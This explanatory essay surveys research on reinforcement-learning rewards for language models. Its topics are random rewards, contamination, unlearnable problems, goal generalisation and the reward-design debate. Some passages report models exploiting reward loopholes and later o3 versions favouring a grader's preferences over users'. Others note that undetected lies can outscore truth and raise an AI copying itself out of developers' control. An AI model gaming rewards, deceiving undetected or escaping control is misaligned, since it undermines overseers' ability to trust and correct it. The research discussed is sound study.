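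This result is evidence against a faulty reward, since a correct solution always scored 1 and a wrong one 0. Even if training adds no new abilities, raising the success rate from 2% to 90% is very useful, because a user with no answer key can't pick the one good answer out of 256. The form of the reward may still partly explain the loss of solvable problems, because scoring each answer separately does nothing to preserve a rare method that also works.

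Yue and colleagues also found that a model can acquire new reasoning patterns by imitating a stronger model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this finding in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem, then picked 10 problems it had solved only after dozens of attempts and 10 it had not solved at all. A teacher supplied worked solutions to those 20, and the model imitated them before ordinary GRPO training. The researchers repeated this cycle twice more.

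Across five starting models and three sets of test problems, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary training with the same kind of reward lowered it by 0.5 points. Testing the bottleneck claim requires keeping the reward fixed while improving something else. This comparison comes close to doing that, and the other change made a large difference. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve, because the new ideas may have come from the teacher. However, Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer and carefully controlled training did extend that range.

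The choice of training problems can also limit learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes between learning which known method to use for each problem and improving the methods themselves. In its experiments, training on easy problems helped only models that knew several methods, and only by improving how they chose among them. The methods themselves improved when the training problems were harder.

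The starting model and the reward can also appear together in one equation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows it from population genetics:

dR/dt = κη σ_R

R is the average reward, σ_R is the spread of rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With a 1-or-0 reward and a success rate p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the answers are right, about 0.22 when 5% are right, and 0 when none are. Progress is therefore fastest on problems the model gets right half the time.

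The same reasoning applies to any behaviour that earns more than the alternatives. Suppose each batch of training multiplies the behaviour's odds by 1.1, so that 50 batches multiply them by about 117. A behaviour that starts in 1% of answers ends up in about 54% of them. One that starts in one answer in a million ends up in about one in 8,500, though the reward favours both equally. The report tested such predictions on 318 training runs, after setting the constant from a single run. In those runs, a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted the outcome better than the starting frequency alone. Changes to the reward function also accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall.

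### Random rewards that raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards that did not depend on its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Basing the reward on correctness may therefore have added only 7.7 points on this model and test.

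Random rewards should cancel out, since they are as likely to reinforce an answer as to discourage it. Shao and colleagues proposed that a safeguard called *clipping* stops them from cancelling. Clipping prevents an update from reinforcing a token further once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%. A token with a probability of 90% never reaches it, because the limit would be 108%. Rare tokens therefore lose some of their random gains, unlike common ones, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which on this account suits the problems.

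*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A model that has memorised the problems may also have memorised the answers, in which case any training that makes it more likely to reproduce them will raise its score. On problems the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

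The paper reproduced the effect on MATH-500 with random rewards and with rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. Both helped the Qwen model but did little for the Llama model or harmed it. The paper also found that the prompt format alone could substantially lower the Qwen model's accuracy before training. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model getting used to the format, which would require very little from a reward.

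Others doubt both accounts. Gupta and Joshi describe a third explanation, which credits the strength of the starting model. The case for it is that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. It also argues that its training problems were not contaminated, since they don't appear among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That argument depends on the list of sources being complete, and it doesn't rule out contamination of the test problems.

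The studies used different prompts, models and settings, so the dispute is still open. But in every explanation, the gain comes from something already in the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) builds on this by training a model on random rewards to measure how well it can do without any information about which answers are right. In one test, the "problems" were strings of random tokens, which the model received either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After 500 training steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions. The paper interprets this to mean that the instruction brings out useful habits and some of the random updates reinforce them.

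Anyone who wants to credit a new reward with an improvement should therefore also train a copy of the model on random rewards. Without that comparison, the designer may credit the reward with gains that came from the starting model, the prompt or a leaked test. Correct rewards still matter, since random rewards were a poor substitute for them on the Llama model and on the clean problems.

### Problems that rewards don't teach

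A model may also earn the reward for a correct answer and still not learn to solve the problem. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model solved on fewer than 10% of attempts before training. They called a problem *unlearnable* if the model earned at least one reward on it during training but still solved it on fewer than 10% of attempts at the end. To reduce the influence of luck, they trained each model three times and counted only problems that were classified the same way in all three runs.

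| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No reward in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 14% | 17% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 32% | 22% | 38% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems. In two of the three models, more problems were unlearnable than learned.

The researchers tested whether the rewards on these problems were just too rare by making every group contain exactly one correct answer and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct answers where necessary. Even then, only the learnable problems improved. Larger groups of 64 answers, looser clipping, and removing the penalty for moving away from the old model also failed to close the gap.

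Chen and colleagues then looked at the *gradient* for each problem, which is the direction in which a correct answer would push the model's parameters. If two problems have similar gradients, learning one helps with the other. Easy problems had very similar gradients. The gradients of unlearnable problems didn't resemble one another or those of any other group, so practicing on the rest of the training set helped little with them. Practicing on similar problems also helped little, even when GPT-5 wrote five variants of each problem that the same strategy would solve.

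Under the score comparison, these are failures of the learner, because a correct solution scores 1 and the learner mostly earns 0. But the reward is partly at fault. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers, it gave much lower marks on the unlearnable problems. Asked for the volume of a solid region, the learner in one case described the region as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied by one eighth for no good reason and got 32, which is correct. An outcome reward reinforces this reasoning as strongly as a real solution, even though none of it would work on another problem.

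A reward for sound reasoning would not reinforce that answer. But it might not be enough, because the gap remained even when the researchers had a model imitate correct solutions from another source. They think the problem is how the model represents these problems before reinforcement learning starts. Models trained on 20 billion extra tokens of text had more similar gradients on hard problems. This is indirect evidence that extra training would help, since it doesn't show whether such models go on to learn the problems. The models in the study were also small, and the 10% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

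### Which goals and habits training leaves behind

The parcel robot with the red door shows that a system can learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people often wrongly imagine that a trained system wants reward, as a person might want money. In most training methods, the reward only determines how much the algorithm strengthens the internal processing that led to an action, so a system that has never considered its reward can't be reinforced for considering it.

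Turner gives the example of a robot that collects rubbish. Training might leave it with the rule that it should grab rubbish when its rubbish detector responds near the centre of its view (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). The rule contains nothing about reward, so the robot would keep grabbing rubbish if the engineers switched the reward off and stopped training. It might also ignore an easier way to raise its score, such as tampering with the counter, because it never tried that during training.

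On this view, "an agent maximises its return" describes the policy that training pushes towards, not the goal of a particular trained system. The score comparison is still useful because it measures what training encourages, but its result doesn't show how the system will behave in other situations.

How an agent behaves outside its training tasks seems to depend partly on which features stand out to it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, then tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. An agent may therefore follow a red door rather than a small printed label, even if following either one earned the same reward in training.

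Turner's argument shows that a system need not seek reward, but it leaves open whether some systems will. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues call Trait Selection Decomposition, bears on this question. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments. A habit such as walking to the red door is reinforced only in buildings with red doors, whereas working out what the grader rewards and doing that can be reinforced in any environment.

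*Physics of RL*, a post that explores a simplified mathematical model, similarly concludes that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by roughly the same factor.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, and used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication on Olmo 3, an open model, that found no such effect. The replication was a project for a training course. Both results could be right, because the two models' training may have differed greatly in length and variety.

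Generalisation can also help the designer. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a much broader training run, and the model improved on a range of related behaviours. So a reward doesn't have to cover every situation. But generalisation also spread the goblins to conversations where no reward had favoured them, and designers can't yet reliably predict which habits will spread.

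### The case for blaming the reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that reward functions deserve their own research field. In his view, they are a tiny part of a program's code but have an enormous influence on what the program does. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With the signs swapped, the same algorithm would become very good at losing. Yet a reinforcement learning textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and the rest on maximising it.

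The example shows that the reward sets the direction of learning. It is weaker evidence that the reward is the bottleneck, because the right reward for a board game had always been obvious. Before AlphaZero, programs lacked a good enough way to learn from that reward.

Byrnes is mostly concerned with a different kind of failure. He expects powerful future systems that learn mainly from rewards, unlike today's language models, and he asks what would make such a system care about people. If a designer tries to punish lying, the penalty applies only when somebody detects the lie, so its code is identical to that of a penalty for getting caught. The score comparison supports his point, since an undetected lie can score higher than the truth.

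Byrnes thinks nearly all existing rewards have this weakness because they depend only on what a system does and what follows from it. A few, such as rewards for curiosity, depend partly on what happens inside the learner. He believes that human social instincts also work this way, and that they show a reward function can produce compassion, at least sometimes. There are still only hypotheses about how they do it.

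Byrnes also accepts that a good reward isn't enough. People often avoid an addictive drug because they expect to enjoy it and don't want to become addicted. Their brains would reward taking the drug, but they act on their learned values instead. A machine could likewise protect goals that its reward no longer supports.

David Silver and Richard Sutton are more hopeful about rewards. In 2025 they proposed that AI systems should learn from long experience in the world, with rewards based on real outcomes instead of people's opinions of an answer. The reward for a fitness assistant might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the reward for a Spanish tutor might depend on exam results. A neural network would combine such measurements into a single number, and user feedback would adjust the combination over time.

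Basing a fitness reward on measured heart rate, sleep and steps has an advantage over asking raters. A flattering fitness plan may please a rater, but the flattery won't lower anyone's resting heart rate. Byrnes objects that adjusting a reward helps only if some setting of it is good. If 100 dials together determine the reward and every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever system for turning the dials doesn't help. The fitness reward has a mild version of this problem. If a punishing routine improves all three measurements but ruins the person's knee, no weighting of those measurements will reflect the damage.

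Silver and Sutton could answer that the user will complain about the knee, and the network will then change the reward. That is probably good enough for a fitness coach. Byrnes worries about actions that can't be undone, such as a system copying itself out of its developers' control, and about harms that the user never notices. So the disagreement depends largely on how often people can discover a mistake in time to fix it, and fitness apps provide little evidence about that.

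### Subjects with a checker and subjects without

If reward design is the main limit, AI should progress fastest where a program can mark the answers, and that is roughly what has happened. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and proof-checking software confirmed the proofs. Progress is much harder to identify in subjects where the reward has to come from a judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the judges mostly preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on medical rubrics.

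The contrast fits the bottleneck claim, but it would also appear for other reasons. A proof checker helps even if it never served as a reward, because a trained system can write thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Mathematics also suits language models because a problem usually fits on a page and there is a huge stock of worked solutions to learn from. An attempt takes minutes, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a treatment worked.

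Without a checker, it is hard both to reward a model and to tell whether it has improved. A model might have become much better at judging contracts without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Progress on such tasks may therefore lag behind progress on checkable tasks by less than it appears to.

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to change only the reward. Adding errors to a good reward in mathematics is the easy half of that experiment, and the results depend on the kind of error. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, random errors sometimes did little harm, while a loophole that the model could learn to exploit ruined its accuracy.

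Improving a poor reward is harder in a subject without a checker, because anyone who could supply an accurate reward would already have a checker. Forecasting offers a way around this. Researchers could take questions about events that have since happened, then train one copy of a model on raters' opinions of how convincing each forecast is and another copy on what happened. The two copies would be trained on the same questions with the same algorithm, so a large difference in their accuracy on new questions would be due to the reward.
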